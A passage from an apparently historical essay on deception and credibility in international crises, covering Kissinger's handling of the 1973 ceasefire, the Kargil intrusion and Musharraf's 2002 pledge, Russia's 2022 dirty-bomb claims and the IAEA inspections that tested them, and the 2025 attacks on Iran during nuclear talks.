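Kissinger later admitted part of this, writing that he had "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis. In his 2003 book *Crisis*, however, he says that he used his meetings with Meir to "establish the cease-fire", whereas according to the American record, he told her that fighting overnight would bring little protest. The book consists of telephone transcripts, so readers would not expect it to cover those meetings in detail. But Burr points out that it also omits Dobrynin's angry telephone call about the alert.

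Jackson and Trachtenberg (2021), in *A Self-Inflicted Wound*, conclude that Kissinger "essentially reneged" on the agreement and encouraged Israel to fight on well after the deadline. The sequence of documents supports this conclusion. Kissinger was already planning to delay when he left Washington, offered Israel extra time from Moscow, and helped it resist a real withdrawal after the fighting resumed.

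The milder explanation is that Kissinger spoke loosely and the Israelis took advantage. "Slightly longer" suggests hours, while Elazar wanted two or three days. Kissinger was also trying to win over an exhausted government that resented not being consulted on the ceasefire, so he may have exaggerated his sympathy. That could also explain why he sounds eager to please in Dinitz's cables. When Kissinger mentioned his advice to Meir, Dinitz replied that Israel had not acted on it, but he could hardly have said anything else, because Israel's official position was that Egypt had broken the ceasefire. Loose talk might explain the conversation in Tel Aviv, but not the offer of a token withdrawal the next day, when Kissinger already knew that the Israelis were on the offensive.

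Events on the battlefield mattered too. The armies were intermingled, Egyptian troops were trying to break out, and Meir might have gone after the Third Army whatever Kissinger said. But Washington had more influence over Israel than it used at first. On the night of 26 October, Kissinger pressed Israel much harder than he had on the 23rd. He told Dinitz that Israel would "not be permitted to destroy the army" and had until 8 a.m. to let non-military supplies through, or the United States would join other Security Council members in taking up the matter. At 6:20 a.m. Israel accepted an Egyptian proposal for direct talks and a supply convoy.

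The evidence best supports the conclusion that Kissinger deliberately deceived Brezhnev about how strictly Washington would hold Israel to the ceasefire. The documents do not prove that he planned the encirclement of the Third Army, and he seems to have expected a smaller violation than the one that followed. Quandt (2023), in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, cautions that historians still understand this war less clearly than the Cuban missile crisis.

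Brezhnev negotiated with Kissinger in person and got the text he had agreed to, so this deception required neither an unwitting messenger nor a false sentence in the agreement. The text was misleading only because of what Kissinger told the Israelis, which Brezhnev could not hear. Brezhnev could see that the fighting had continued, but it would have continued in much the same way if Israel had ignored American advice, and Kissinger could blame the Israelis for it.

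This would have been harder if UN observers had been on the canal at 6:52 p.m. on 22 October, when the ceasefire was due to begin. Resolution 338 did not provide for any, so no neutral party recorded where the armies stood at that time. The Security Council added observers the next day, after the line had moved.

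## India and Pakistan: the Kargil intrusion of 1999 and the pledge of 2002

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Nine months later their prime ministers met in Lahore, Pakistan, and promised to work for peace, while two private envoys looked for a settlement of Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. In early May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and taken the heights near Kargil. In June 2002, with the two armies again close to war, an American envoy brought Delhi a Pakistani promise to permanently stop militants from crossing the line. Many Indians felt deceived both times. It is disputed whether Pakistan's prime minister knew what his army was doing in 1999, and whether the country's military ruler in 2002 intended to keep his promise or was able to.

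### Lahore and the talks in a Delhi hotel

On 20 February 1999, the Indian prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, arrived in Lahore on the first bus of a new service. He and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, signed a declaration promising to intensify their efforts to resolve Kashmir and other disputes. In *I had gone to Lahore with a message of goodwill*, Wheeler (2009) notes that India afterwards cut back surveillance flights near the Line of Control and played down reports of Pakistani military activity there.

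Sartaj Aziz, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in an interview for Frontline's *The truth about the Lahore Summit* (2002) that Vajpayee and Sharif had set up their back channel in New York in September 1998. Vajpayee chose R. K. Mishra, chairman of a newspaper group, and Sharif chose Niaz Naik, a retired foreign secretary. In Choudhury's *After The Lahore Summit*, Naik describes checking into an ordinary tourist hotel in Delhi on 27 March 1999, where he ate in his room and met Mishra every day. The two men ruled out turning the Line of Control into a border, dividing Kashmir by religion, and making Kashmir independent. Naik then suggested the Chenab river as a boundary. Mishra did not know where it ran. Naik bought a tourist map in the lobby because asking either foreign ministry for a proper one would have aroused suspicion.

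Naik later claimed that India and Pakistan would have reached an agreement by September or October if not for the Kargil intrusion. This seems optimistic, since Naik himself said that Mishra had neither accepted nor rejected the Chenab idea, and Aziz said that the two men had only explored options and kept no records.

On 1 April Vajpayee gave Naik a message for Sharif, asking that there be no shelling or infiltration while the talks continued. According to Frontline, Sharif received it well two days later. India complained of infiltration on 11 April. On 7 May, when Pakistani troops were already on the heights, Pakistan promised to take appropriate steps.

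Naik also said that the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, did not know everything about the back channel, just as Sharif did not know the scale of the operation. Outlook's *LoC As Border* reports a brigadier's reply that Kargil had taken months to plan, so the army could not have launched it to wreck talks it had only just heard about. His point is fair, since Musharraf had already given his commanders the go-ahead by the time of the Lahore summit (Hindustan Times, 2024). *Did Sharif know about Kargil before Atal's bus yatra?* (Devasher, 2018) adds that Pakistan had considered and rejected such an operation at least twice before. The operation could still ruin the hotel talks, even if the army did not know about them.

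### What Sharif knew

On 17 May, when Indian newspapers were already reporting the intrusion, the army gave Sharif a detailed briefing. Zehra (2018), in *The making of the Kargil disaster*, reconstructs it from interviews with officers, ministers and officials. The generals used maps that had symbols but no text and did not clearly mark the Line of Control. They showed Sharif scores of captured positions without mentioning that Pakistani troops had crossed the line. They gave the impression that mujahideen (Islamic guerrillas) were doing the fighting and the army was only supplying them. One general told Sharif that he would go down in history as the prime minister who had resolved Kashmir.

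That evening the defence secretary, a retired general, spoke to Sharif at his residence. He asked whether Sharif had allowed the army to cross the Line of Control (LoC), and warned that crossing it could mean war. "Why a war?" Sharif replied. "And who has crossed the LoC?" The next morning Sharif asked Musharraf whether the army had crossed the line. Musharraf admitted crossing it on his own responsibility and offered to withdraw the troops if ordered. Sharif did not order a withdrawal, and said the government would support the army from then on.

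Musharraf, by contrast, claimed in his memoirs that he had briefed Sharif twice before the summit, on 29 January and 5 February, and again on 12 March, as Wheeler notes. Sharif has given more than one account. According to Dawn, he told an Indian news agency that he had learnt of the intrusion from an urgent call by Vajpayee in May. The Daily Mirror reports that he told *India Today* he had agreed to the operation because only insurgents would carry it out. According to Naik, Sharif found out on 26 April.

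Musharraf is a weak witness, because his memoirs also deny that Pakistani troops crossed the line. Sharif had just as strong a motive to plead ignorance, and he was not wholly ignorant. The officer who opened the 17 May briefing said that in March Sharif had approved a plan to "upgrade the freedom movement in Kashmir". General Shahid Aziz, who headed the analysis wing of the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence agency, recalled hearing that Sharif had asked the generals when they would give him Kashmir. But according to Dawn, Aziz first noticed the operation in intercepted radio traffic that showed Indian forces panicking. If the army had not told the agency's chief analyst, it could also have kept the details from a civilian prime minister.

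Sharif most likely signed the Lahore Declaration without knowing that his soldiers would seize ground across the Line of Control. It is harder to clear him of misleading Vajpayee about the militants, because he warmly received a request to stop infiltration only weeks after approving a plan to step up the insurgency.

If this is right, Sharif was an unwitting messenger at Lahore, kept ignorant by his subordinates as Bolshakov had been by his superiors in 1962. Vajpayee may have been right that Sharif wanted peace. But Sharif could not bind an army that was pursuing its own policy, and his sincerity was not evidence of where its troops were.

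Vajpayee sent Mishra to Islamabad on the day of the briefing. ThePrint's *Book reveals secret talks and 'Chenab Formula' for J&K before Kargil war* (2025) describes Mishra asking Sharif directly whether he had known about Kargil when he signed the declaration. At a later meeting Sharif suggested a walk in the garden, apparently because he suspected his house was bugged. According to Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book* (2020), Vajpayee concluded that Sharif was "more a prisoner of circumstances than anything else". The source is a book by Vajpayee's private secretary, and it was convenient for Vajpayee to believe that he had not misjudged Sharif. In any case, Sharif knew from 18 May that the army had crossed the Line of Control, and he chose to back it.

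Sharif did not always favour peace more than Musharraf did. In an account reported by Dawn, the American general Anthony Zinni, who pressed Pakistan to withdraw, recalled that Sharif was reluctant because he feared losing face, and that Musharraf encouraged him to listen. Dawn also reported that Bruce Riedel, President Clinton's adviser on South Asia, wrote that the Pakistani army had mobilised its nuclear arsenal in July 1999 without Sharif's knowledge. If Riedel was right, even an honest assurance from the prime minister about nuclear weapons would have been unreliable that month.

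### How the mujahideen story collapsed

Pakistan publicly maintained that only mujahideen were fighting at Kargil. But during a presentation to Sharif on 17 May, an ISI general had said there were no mujahideen in the area of the operation, which contradicted the rest of the presentation.

Pakistan's own officers were among the first to undermine its cover story. In late May the head of military intelligence briefed Western military attachés, who understood him to have acknowledged that Pakistani troops were present. The United States, which had until then believed that the fighters were mujahideen, called on Pakistan to withdraw. Tariq Altaf, a senior official at the Pakistani foreign ministry, summoned the American ambassador, William Milam, to ask why the United States was making such an accusation. Milam answered that the Pakistani army itself had told the Americans. Milam recalled to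 Zehra that it was as if Altaf "had been kicked and his face fell". Altaf had apparently believed the falsehood he was defending. The intelligence chief said that the attachés had misquoted him.

India had recordings of two telephone calls, on 26 and 29 May, between Musharraf and his chief of the general staff, Mohammad Aziz. According to NewsX, they discussed, among other things, the downing of an Indian helicopter and Sartaj Aziz's visit to Delhi. Dawn reported that Vajpayee's private secretary wrote that the recordings made it clear that the army was involved and that the mujahideen had a minor role, if any. In early June Mishra and an Indian diplomat, Vivek Katju, took the tapes to Islamabad for Sharif. NewsMobile reports that Mishra handed them over with a transcript and indicated that India had more. Vajpayee was now using the back channel to send evidence, and Sharif knew both generals,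 so he could judge for himself whether the voices were theirs.

India played the tapes to the press on 11 June, the day before Sartaj Aziz came to Delhi for talks. In the Indian Embassy's *Statement by External Affairs Minister* (1999), Jaswant Singh said he wanted to expose Pakistan's plans and prevent it from reopening the question of where the Line of Control ran. He also said this was only part of the evidence. India had therefore chosen what to release and when, and it had an interest in claiming that it had authenticated the voices. But Pakistan's later conduct supports the Indian case. A review of Zehra's book from Riphah International University describes how the Pakistani embassy denied receiving soldiers' bodies, to keep up the pretence that they were Kashmiri fighters. The army later awarded the same men its highest decorations for bravery.

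In Delhi, Aziz suggested that United Nations observers establish where the line ran, after which Pakistan would "adjust". India insisted that the Pakistanis leave first. Aziz had heard Musharraf's critics say in May that troops were across the line, so the offer looks like a way to gain time while Pakistan held the heights. But it might have been sincere, because the army was still telling its own government that the line was "fuzzy", and observers could have proved Pakistan wrong. India had its own reason to refuse, since it did not want outsiders to treat the line as open to question.

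On the day of those talks, the CIA warned that India and Pakistan "could miscalculate and inadvertently begin a war before they are ready". In the same analysis, included in the Clinton Library's *Kashmir* (2026), the agency suggested that Pakistan might move first because it mistakenly believed it was winning.

The back channel then failed, perhaps because of a simple misunderstanding. Naik said that on 26 June Vajpayee accepted four points for ending the fighting, and that Sharif was to stop in Delhi on his way back from China to announce a deal. Instead of the expected invitation, India sent a fax that Naik called a "statement of war". A commentary in Frontline claims that Naik had misunderstood what he heard in Delhi and misled his own government. Nobody kept a record that could settle the matter. Sharif went to Washington on 4 July and agreed with Clinton to withdraw. India had lost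 527 soldiers, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The promise to Armitage

Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999, so in the next crisis the man who made Pakistan's promises also commanded its army. But India now wanted a promise about militants. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and the two countries together deployed almost a million troops. In January 2002 Musharraf promised to crack down on militants. In May other gunmen attacked army housing in Jammu, in Indian Kashmir, and killed relatives of Indian soldiers. Vajpayee told troops near the front that "the time has come for a decisive battle".

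Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, met Musharraf in Islamabad on 6 June. According to a Washington Post account quoted by the journalist Maass, Armitage asked, "What can I tell the Indians?" Musharraf had already pledged to halt infiltration. Armitage then introduced the phrase that proved decisive in the crisis, asking whether Musharraf would now promise a "permanent end", and Musharraf said yes.

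Accounts of the promise soon differed. The American analyst Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, describes a pledge that Musharraf would do his "utmost" to cease infiltration permanently. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said in a briefing reproduced by Outlook that Musharraf had given assurances that the end of infiltration "would be permanent". Boucher's version is the stronger promise, because continued crossings would break it even if Musharraf had done his utmost to stop them. Musharraf also told Armitage that nothing was happening across the line. *Infiltration into Kashmir has gone down* (Suhrawardy, 2002) reports that a day later American officials saw infiltration "down significantly", which suggests that some was continuing.

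In Delhi on 7 June, Armitage told Vajpayee he believed Musharraf was serious, VOA's *India, Pakistan No Longer on Brink of War, Says Armitage* (2002) reported. At the Indians' request, he announced the pledge publicly, which made it harder for Musharraf to deny. Jaswant Singh called the pledge "a step forward" and said India would respond positively if it could verify that Pakistan was keeping its promise, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *India, Pakistan tone down vitriol*. Within days India reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft.

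About two weeks later, Musharraf told *Newsweek* that he had never promised to stop infiltration permanently. *Dawn* reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell read the interview and telephoned him on 23 June, and that Musharraf gave the assurance again. In an interview with *The Washington Post*, Musharraf repeated four times that nothing was happening across the line but declined to give specifics. *Dawn* also reported that, beyond de-escalation along the border, he wanted India to start a dialogue and reduce what he called atrocities.

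### Whether India was misled

Infiltration fell for a time. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *India sees its terror concerns as lost in war on terror*, even India admitted that cross-border violence had fallen slightly for a few months, but by April 2003 senior American officials acknowledged that it was rising again. Militant groups that Musharraf had banned were operating under new names. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, complained that Washington had promised India's leaders a permanent and verifiable end to terrorism, then forgotten the promise once the armies went home.

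The evidence does not prove that Musharraf was lying on 6 June, because no Pakistani document or admission shows that he did not mean to keep his promise. His denial to *Newsweek* suggests bad faith, but he may have been reassuring Pakistanis who would have seen a permanent halt as surrender, or objecting to an American wording that went further than he had intended. Pakistan could also complain that India had accepted the concession without starting talks.

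It is also unclear how far Musharraf controlled the militants. In 1993 the CIA found that attacks in Kashmir were increasing even though Pakistan had reduced its support, because the larger groups were largely self-sufficient in arms. Violence inside Indian Kashmir was therefore a poor measure of whether Pakistan was keeping its word. Crossings were a better measure, since the Pakistani army held its side of the line. They fell sharply some years later, when Musharraf was offering new ideas for a settlement. This suggests that he could have done more in 2002, though the groups themselves may have changed in the intervening years.

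Armitage made Musharraf's promise more believable. India had not believed Musharraf's earlier pledges, as an American television interviewer pointed out to Armitage on 10 June (transcript in Outlook, 2002). Musharraf had now given the same assurance to Powell and President Bush, and breaking it would damage his relations with a government whose support he needed. But the United States could not stop anyone from crossing the Line of Control. When Musharraf backed away from the pledge, Powell called and got another assurance, which was easy to give. The United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, so it had reason not to punish him for keeping the pledge only in part.

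Indian leaders had made their response to the pledge conditional on verification, and Indian officials were already saying in June that they saw no noticeable decrease in infiltration. They began to demobilise only after state elections in Kashmir that autumn, when they had months of their own evidence. The pledge had also given them a way to step back from a war that, in Krepon's judgment, neither side wanted. But by demobilising, India gave up the threat that had led Musharraf to make the pledge.

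On a later visit, Armitage passed on another assurance from Musharraf, that there were no training camps in Pakistani Kashmir. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, replied that there was "plenty of evidence" of camps there and in Pakistan itself. According to Dawn, an Indian spokesman added that nobody could describe Armitage's visit as carrying messages between the two countries.

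## Russia's "dirty bomb" calls of October 2022

On 23 October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. He claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a "dirty bomb" on its own territory. Unlike Kennedy, who could not be sure in 1962 that Feklisov was speaking for his government, the ministers knew that Shoigu was speaking for his, but they still had to decide whether to believe him. Washington, London and Paris publicly rejected the claim within a day. Eleven days after the calls, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said its inspectors had found nothing to support the claim.

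A dirty bomb is a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. The blast scatters the material but sets off no nuclear chain reaction, so the bomb destroys far less than a nuclear weapon and does much of its harm through contamination and panic. It does not require enriched uranium or plutonium, because a strong radioactive source from a hospital or factory is enough.

### The claim and the evidence for it

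Moscow's summaries of the calls differed. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, Shoigu raised the dirty bomb with the British, French and Turkish ministers, and spoke to the French minister of a "steady tendency towards further, uncontrolled escalation". The summary of his call with Lloyd Austin, the American defense secretary, did not mention the bomb. Shoigu probably raised it with Austin too, since Meduza's *Russian Foreign Ministry spokesperson reiterates dirty bomb claims* (2022) describes him alerting all four ministers individually.

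The next day, Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological defence troops, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to make the bomb and that the work was "at the final stage", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He also alleged that the Ukrainian president's office had been in contact with Britain about obtaining nuclear technology. TASS's *Kiev may disguise dirty bomb as Russian weapons malfunction, warns top brass* reports that he also said Ukraine could pass off the explosion as the accidental detonation of a small Russian nuclear weapon. By 25 October, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, was naming specific facilities, including an ore-processing plant in Zhovti Vody.

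Russia also published pictures, and journalists soon traced some of them. The Foreign Ministry had posted a photograph of plastic bags as evidence that Ukraine was building a bomb with uranium and plutonium. DW, the German broadcaster, noticed that the label on the bags was in Slovenian. Slovenia's radioactive waste agency had taken the photograph in 2010 for presentations. The bags held smoke detectors, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022). The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, identified another picture as a reactor in St Petersburg that President Vladimir Putin had started up by video link.

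These mistakes discredited the public case, but they don't show whether Shoigu had seen real intelligence. A ministry with such intelligence might publish stock photographs to avoid exposing a source. But it would also have had good reason to show the four ministers better evidence in private, and there is no sign that Shoigu persuaded any of them.

### The Western reply

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and France responded jointly in the UK government's *Rejecting Russia's false allegations about Ukraine* (2022). They called the allegations "transparently false" and said the world would see through any attempt to use them "as a pretext for escalation". They also promised to keep supporting Ukraine and confirmed that Shoigu had asked for the calls.

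They reached this judgment before any inspector visited the sites. They based it on what they knew of Ukraine, and probably also on how implausible the alleged plan was. Ukraine depended on Western weapons, and contaminating its own land to frame Russia would have put that supply at risk.

Shoigu had also made the claim easy to discuss by giving the same warning to four governments on one day, whereas Bolshakov had given his assurances to Robert Kennedy alone. After speaking to Shoigu, Austin telephoned the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, so the two could compare what they had heard.

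All of the governments kept taking Russian calls. On Monday the heads of the American and Russian armed forces spoke for the first time since May, DW reported. Governments still need these lines of communication after a false alarm, because the next warning, whether about a nuclear weapon or an AI system, might be true.

### Why Russia might have made the claim

The Western governments openly suspected a pretext. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said that Russia often accuses others of what it plans itself, according to Ukrinform's *U.S., France, Britain reject any Russian pretext for escalation*. Kirillov's story would have suited such a plan, because if Russia had used a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine, it would already have told the world to expect a Ukrainian bomb disguised as one. Seddon and Olearchyk (2022) reported in *Western capitals say Moscow's allegations of impending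 radioactive attack by Kyiv* that Kirillov's ministry also announced it had "readied forces and capabilities" to deal with radioactive contamination. A government planning an attack might make such preparations, but so might one that feared an attack or wanted to look as if it did.

American officials said at the time that they saw no indication Russia had decided to use a nuclear weapon, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian War. Day 244* (2022). Later reporting showed they were more worried than this suggested. In March 2024 Jim Sciutto of CNN reported that the Biden administration had prepared in late 2022 for a possible Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine, and that officials had feared the dirty-bomb story might be cover for one. This is evidence of what Washington feared, not of what Moscow intended. No such attack followed, either because Russia had never planned one or because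 the public rejection of the story had removed the pretext.

Shoigu may instead have wanted to frighten Ukraine's backers. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia was unlikely to stage a dirty-bomb attack imminently and blame Ukraine, and judged that he was probably trying to slow or stop Western military aid. The timing fits this explanation, because Russia had suffered weeks of defeats in southern and eastern Ukraine (International Business Times, 2022). His choice of whom to call also fits, since the United States, Britain and France were all arming Ukraine.

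A threat of this kind, unlike the Soviet assurances about Cuba, can work even on someone who doesn't believe the story. A minister who thought Shoigu was lying still had to ask why Russia was suddenly talking about radioactive weapons, and the possible answers were alarming. The ministers publicly reaffirmed their support for Ukraine, so if Shoigu meant to weaken that support through fear, he had no visible success. It is harder to tell whether the calls made anyone more cautious in private.

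Moscow may have believed its own claim. Putin called for the IAEA to inspect Ukraine's nuclear sites "as fast as possible", according to TRT World's *No 'undeclared nuclear activities', dirty bomb evidence in Ukraine*. A leader who knew the claim was false would have had reason to avoid an inspection, but Ukraine had already invited the inspectors, so Putin gave up nothing by agreeing. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, insisted in TASS's *Kiev's threat to use "dirty bomb" is obvious* (2022) that Western distrust did not make the threat any less real, which was true in principle but was not evidence of a threat.

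Shoigu could have been repeating bad intelligence in good faith, as Dobrynin repeated Moscow's assurances in September 1962. No Russian document or admission shows that he knew the claim was false, so this remains a case of alleged deception. Russia was most likely trying to frighten Ukraine's backers, which would explain the timing, the choice of ministers and the poor evidence without assuming that Russia had decided on an attack. Officials who made the claim to apply pressure could also have kept it as a possible excuse for an attack.

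### How the inspectors checked it

On 24 October, the day after the calls, Ukraine asked the IAEA in writing to inspect two sites named in Russia's accusations, the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv and the plant in Zhovti Vody. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied publicly the same day in the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspectors to Visit Two Nuclear Locations in Ukraine* (2022). He said that inspectors already visited both sites regularly and had found nothing undeclared at one of them a month earlier.

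The agency could inspect under existing agreements. In 1998 Ukraine had accepted IAEA safeguards, which let inspectors check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2006 it brought into force an additional protocol that gives them wider access. The inspectors used a procedure called complementary access, in which they visit a site to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

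On 27 October Grossi briefed the UN Security Council in private. In the IAEA's *Update 121* (2022), he promised to give his conclusions to the agency's governing board and "immediately after to the public", because of the urgency. The inspections began on 31 October, according to Interfax's *IAEA starts inspections at two nuclear sites in Ukraine*. The inspectors also visited a third site that Russia had named, the Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant in Dnipro. On 3 November, ten days after Ukraine's first request, the IAEA (2022) announced that they had inspected all three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials.

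Ukraine gave the inspectors unrestricted access. They paid particular attention to shielded containers and hot cells, the shielded chambers where technicians handle highly radioactive material remotely. Anyone assembling a powerful dirty bomb would probably need such equipment to survive the work. The inspectors measured neutron and gamma radiation on the spot and found only background levels. They also took environmental samples, which laboratories can analyse for tiny traces of past and current work.

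The laboratory results were still pending in mid-November, and Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, said Moscow would wait for them. He pointed out in TASS's *Russia to wait for results of IAEA's samples taken in Ukraine* that only two inspectors had gone and that the inspections had lasted a few hours.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), published in February, gives the results for each site:

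| Site | What the laboratories found |
|---|---|
| Institute for Nuclear Research, Kyiv | Traces of nuclear materials and radioisotopes, consistent with earlier samples and declared work |
| Eastern Mining and Processing Plant, Zhovti Vody | Natural uranium only |
| Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant, Dnipro | No traces of nuclear or radioactive material |

None of the samples contained evidence of high explosives. The uranium at Zhovti Vody was expected because the plant processes uranium ore. In Kyiv, without the earlier samples, the inspectors would have had much more trouble explaining the radioactive traces they found at an accused site.

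### What made a quick answer possible

Russia's accusation was unusually easy to test because it named the sites and said the work was nearly finished, so the material and equipment should have been there. If Shoigu had said only that Ukraine was planning a dirty bomb somewhere, the inspectors would not have known where to start. The IAEA was also hard to dismiss as a Western instrument, because Russia was a member and Putin had called for it to inspect.

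Ukraine had strong reasons to consent. It needed to reassure the governments arming it, and it gave up few secrets by opening two sites that inspectors already knew. The invitation was also a credible signal of innocence, because a government hiding a dirty bomb would have risked exposure by inviting inspectors.

Suppose an outsider had begun with a 10% estimate that bomb work was going on at the named sites. In a hundred such situations, Ukraine would be innocent in 90 and guilty in 10. If it invited inspectors 90% of the time when innocent and 20% of the time when guilty, inspectors would be invited in 81 of the innocent cases and 2 of the guilty ones. Even if they missed the work half the time, they would find nothing in only 1 guilty case, compared with 81 innocent ones. The invitation and the clean inspection together should therefore have lowered the outsider's estimate to about 1%.

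He learned much less from the visits about whether a bomb was hidden elsewhere. If Ukraine had hidden one, it could have invited inspectors to the three sites just as readily, and they would have found the same thing. The IAEA (2022) put the number of radioactive sources in use in Ukraine at about 5,000, including medical and research equipment, though only a fraction were in the most dangerous categories. Inspectors could not have searched every place that held a source.

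Russia claimed after the inspections that Ukraine had erased the evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *IAEA inspectors find no trace of Ukrainian 'dirty bomb'*. The inspectors arrived eight days after Shoigu's calls, which left time to move material. Cutting or grinding uranium or plutonium leaves fine particles on surfaces, and removing every trace would have been difficult. But many industrial and medical sources come sealed in metal capsules, and someone could have driven an intact capsule away without leaving residue. The inspection is therefore strong evidence against Russia's description of advanced work at these sites, but weaker evidence against the brief storage of a sealed source.

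The inspectors also could not test Russia's claims about orders from Kyiv or conversations with Britain, because neither would leave physical material to sample. Moscow did not accept even the findings they could make. The Jerusalem Post (2022) reported that on 18 November, two weeks after the agency's announcement, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were "probably no grounds to be satisfied" with its work.

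## Talks with Iran before the attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were to meet for a sixth round of talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, three days after President Trump had said he would decide about a strike "within the next two weeks". On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, two days after another round had ended with a plan to meet in Vienna. An appointment for more talks contains no claim that inspectors could test, unlike Shoigu's dirty-bomb story, but the other side may take it to mean that no attack will come before the meeting. In 1969 Chinese leaders feared that Moscow was using planned talks to lull them before an attack.

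People who call the Iran talks a ruse can mean different things. The talks may have been a sham from the start, or sincere until somebody decided to strike. The attackers may also have used the expectation of more talks to catch Iran off guard, even if the talks began sincerely.

### The meeting planned for 15 June 2025

The talks opened in Oman on 12 April 2025. Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, led the delegations, and Omani mediators carried messages between them. In *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks*, Lob (2025) counts five rounds by the end of May. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and the deadline passed on 12 June.

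There is little evidence that the Americans negotiated in bad faith from the beginning. The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* reports that the Israeli prime minister already had a plan to attack, and had to delay it when Trump told him that the United States would talk to Iran directly. Some White House officials worried that Netanyahu would attack without Trump's permission. But Trump was also preparing for the talks to fail. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that he shared intelligence and planned operations with Israel throughout the talks. Israel's leaders thought that world opinion would accept an attack more readily if Trump had tried diplomacy first.

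Berman's *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran* cites an Israeli official who said that Netanyahu decided on Monday 9 June to go ahead with the attack. Over the next few days, Israeli officials leaked a false story that Trump had told Netanyahu by telephone to drop the idea of an attack. They also announced that two senior Israelis would fly to see Witkoff before Sunday's talks, but Berman concluded that this meeting was never scheduled. Straight Arrow News' *Israel’s ‘Operation Narnia’ to strike Iran was years in the making*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that Israeli officials publicly ruled out an attack before the talks. The evidence that Israel used the talks to achieve surprise is strong because an Israeli official described the campaign to Berman on the day of the attack.

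America's part is less certain. Two Israeli officials said in Axios' *Israel's strike on Iran was 8 months in the making* (2025) that Trump had only pretended to oppose the attack and that Israel had "a clear U.S. green light". The American side did not confirm this. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the attack "unilateral", and Trump said he had known it was coming but that American forces took no part. Israel gained if Iran thought Washington was behind the attack, while Washington had reason to deny involvement because it wanted to keep Iranian missiles away from American bases. Israeli officials also said they had misled reporters all week, so their claim needs independent support.

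Mekhennet and colleagues interviewed American, Israeli, Iranian and Arab officials and wrote that the planned diplomacy "was a ruse", that Washington knew Israel had decided to strike, and that American and Israeli officials encouraged reports of a rift. But officials interviewed by the *New York Times*, as summarised by Ynet, said Trump had struggled for months to restrain Netanyahu. Both accounts could be true if Trump stopped resisting in the last week before the strike.

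On 12 June Trump told reporters that an Israeli strike "could very well happen", which would be an odd thing to say if he was trying to make Iran feel safe. But he also said that a deal was "fairly close", and as the Israeli planes took off he posted that he remained committed to a diplomatic solution. If he already knew that the attack was coming, he left a meeting scheduled that he expected the attack to prevent, which would be at least a deliberate omission. There is good evidence that he helped plan the deception, but it comes from unnamed sources.

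The supposed rift probably mattered as much as the date of the talks. Michael Doran, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, argues that Iran's leaders thought Israel could not withstand their missiles without American help, so they did not expect Netanyahu to act alone. Israel killed several senior Iranian commanders in their homes, which suggests they did not expect an attack that night.

### Trump's "two weeks"

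After the Israeli attack, Trump tried again for an agreement. In a proposal dated 15 June and sent through Qatari diplomats, Washington offered to lift all sanctions if Iran stopped supporting armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas and replaced its enrichment plants with facilities that could not enrich uranium. Iran rejected the offer. Trump also tried to arrange a meeting in Istanbul. According to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025), Vice President JD Vance and Witkoff had started packing when the plan collapsed on 16 June. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, was in hiding and nobody could reach him to approve it. The American terms were harsh, but these efforts are hard to explain if Trump had no interest in a deal.

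Trump had largely decided to strike by 17 June, according to The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025). On 19 June his press secretary read out a statement from him that cited a "substantial chance of negotiations" and promised a decision within two weeks. The newspaper called this "almost entirely a deception". Trump gave the order at about 5 p.m. on 20 June, and the first American bombs fell on the enrichment plant at Fordo at 2:10 a.m. on 22 June, Iranian time. His statement was a palter, a misleading claim that is literally true, because a decision made the next day does fall within two weeks.

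The armed forces also used deception. One group of B-2 bombers flew west towards Guam with its transponders on so that civilian flight trackers could follow it, while seven others flew east to Iran with theirs off.

One Trump adviser told Axios, "It was a headfake," meaning a feint. An Israeli official said that when Trump spoke of two weeks, he had already decided to authorise an attack and knew when it would happen. An American official said that Trump would still have called it off if he had seen a diplomatic opening. This is believable, because he had cancelled strikes on Iran at the last minute in 2019. But even if the American official was right, Trump would still have misled Iran about how soon an attack might come.

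Advisers have reason to make a successful operation sound more carefully planned than it was. In The New York Times's less flattering account, Trump's threats on social media had alarmed the planners so much that one military official called him the "biggest threat to opsec" (operational security). The two-week statement partly repaired the damage. It also gave Trump some relief from supporters who opposed a war.

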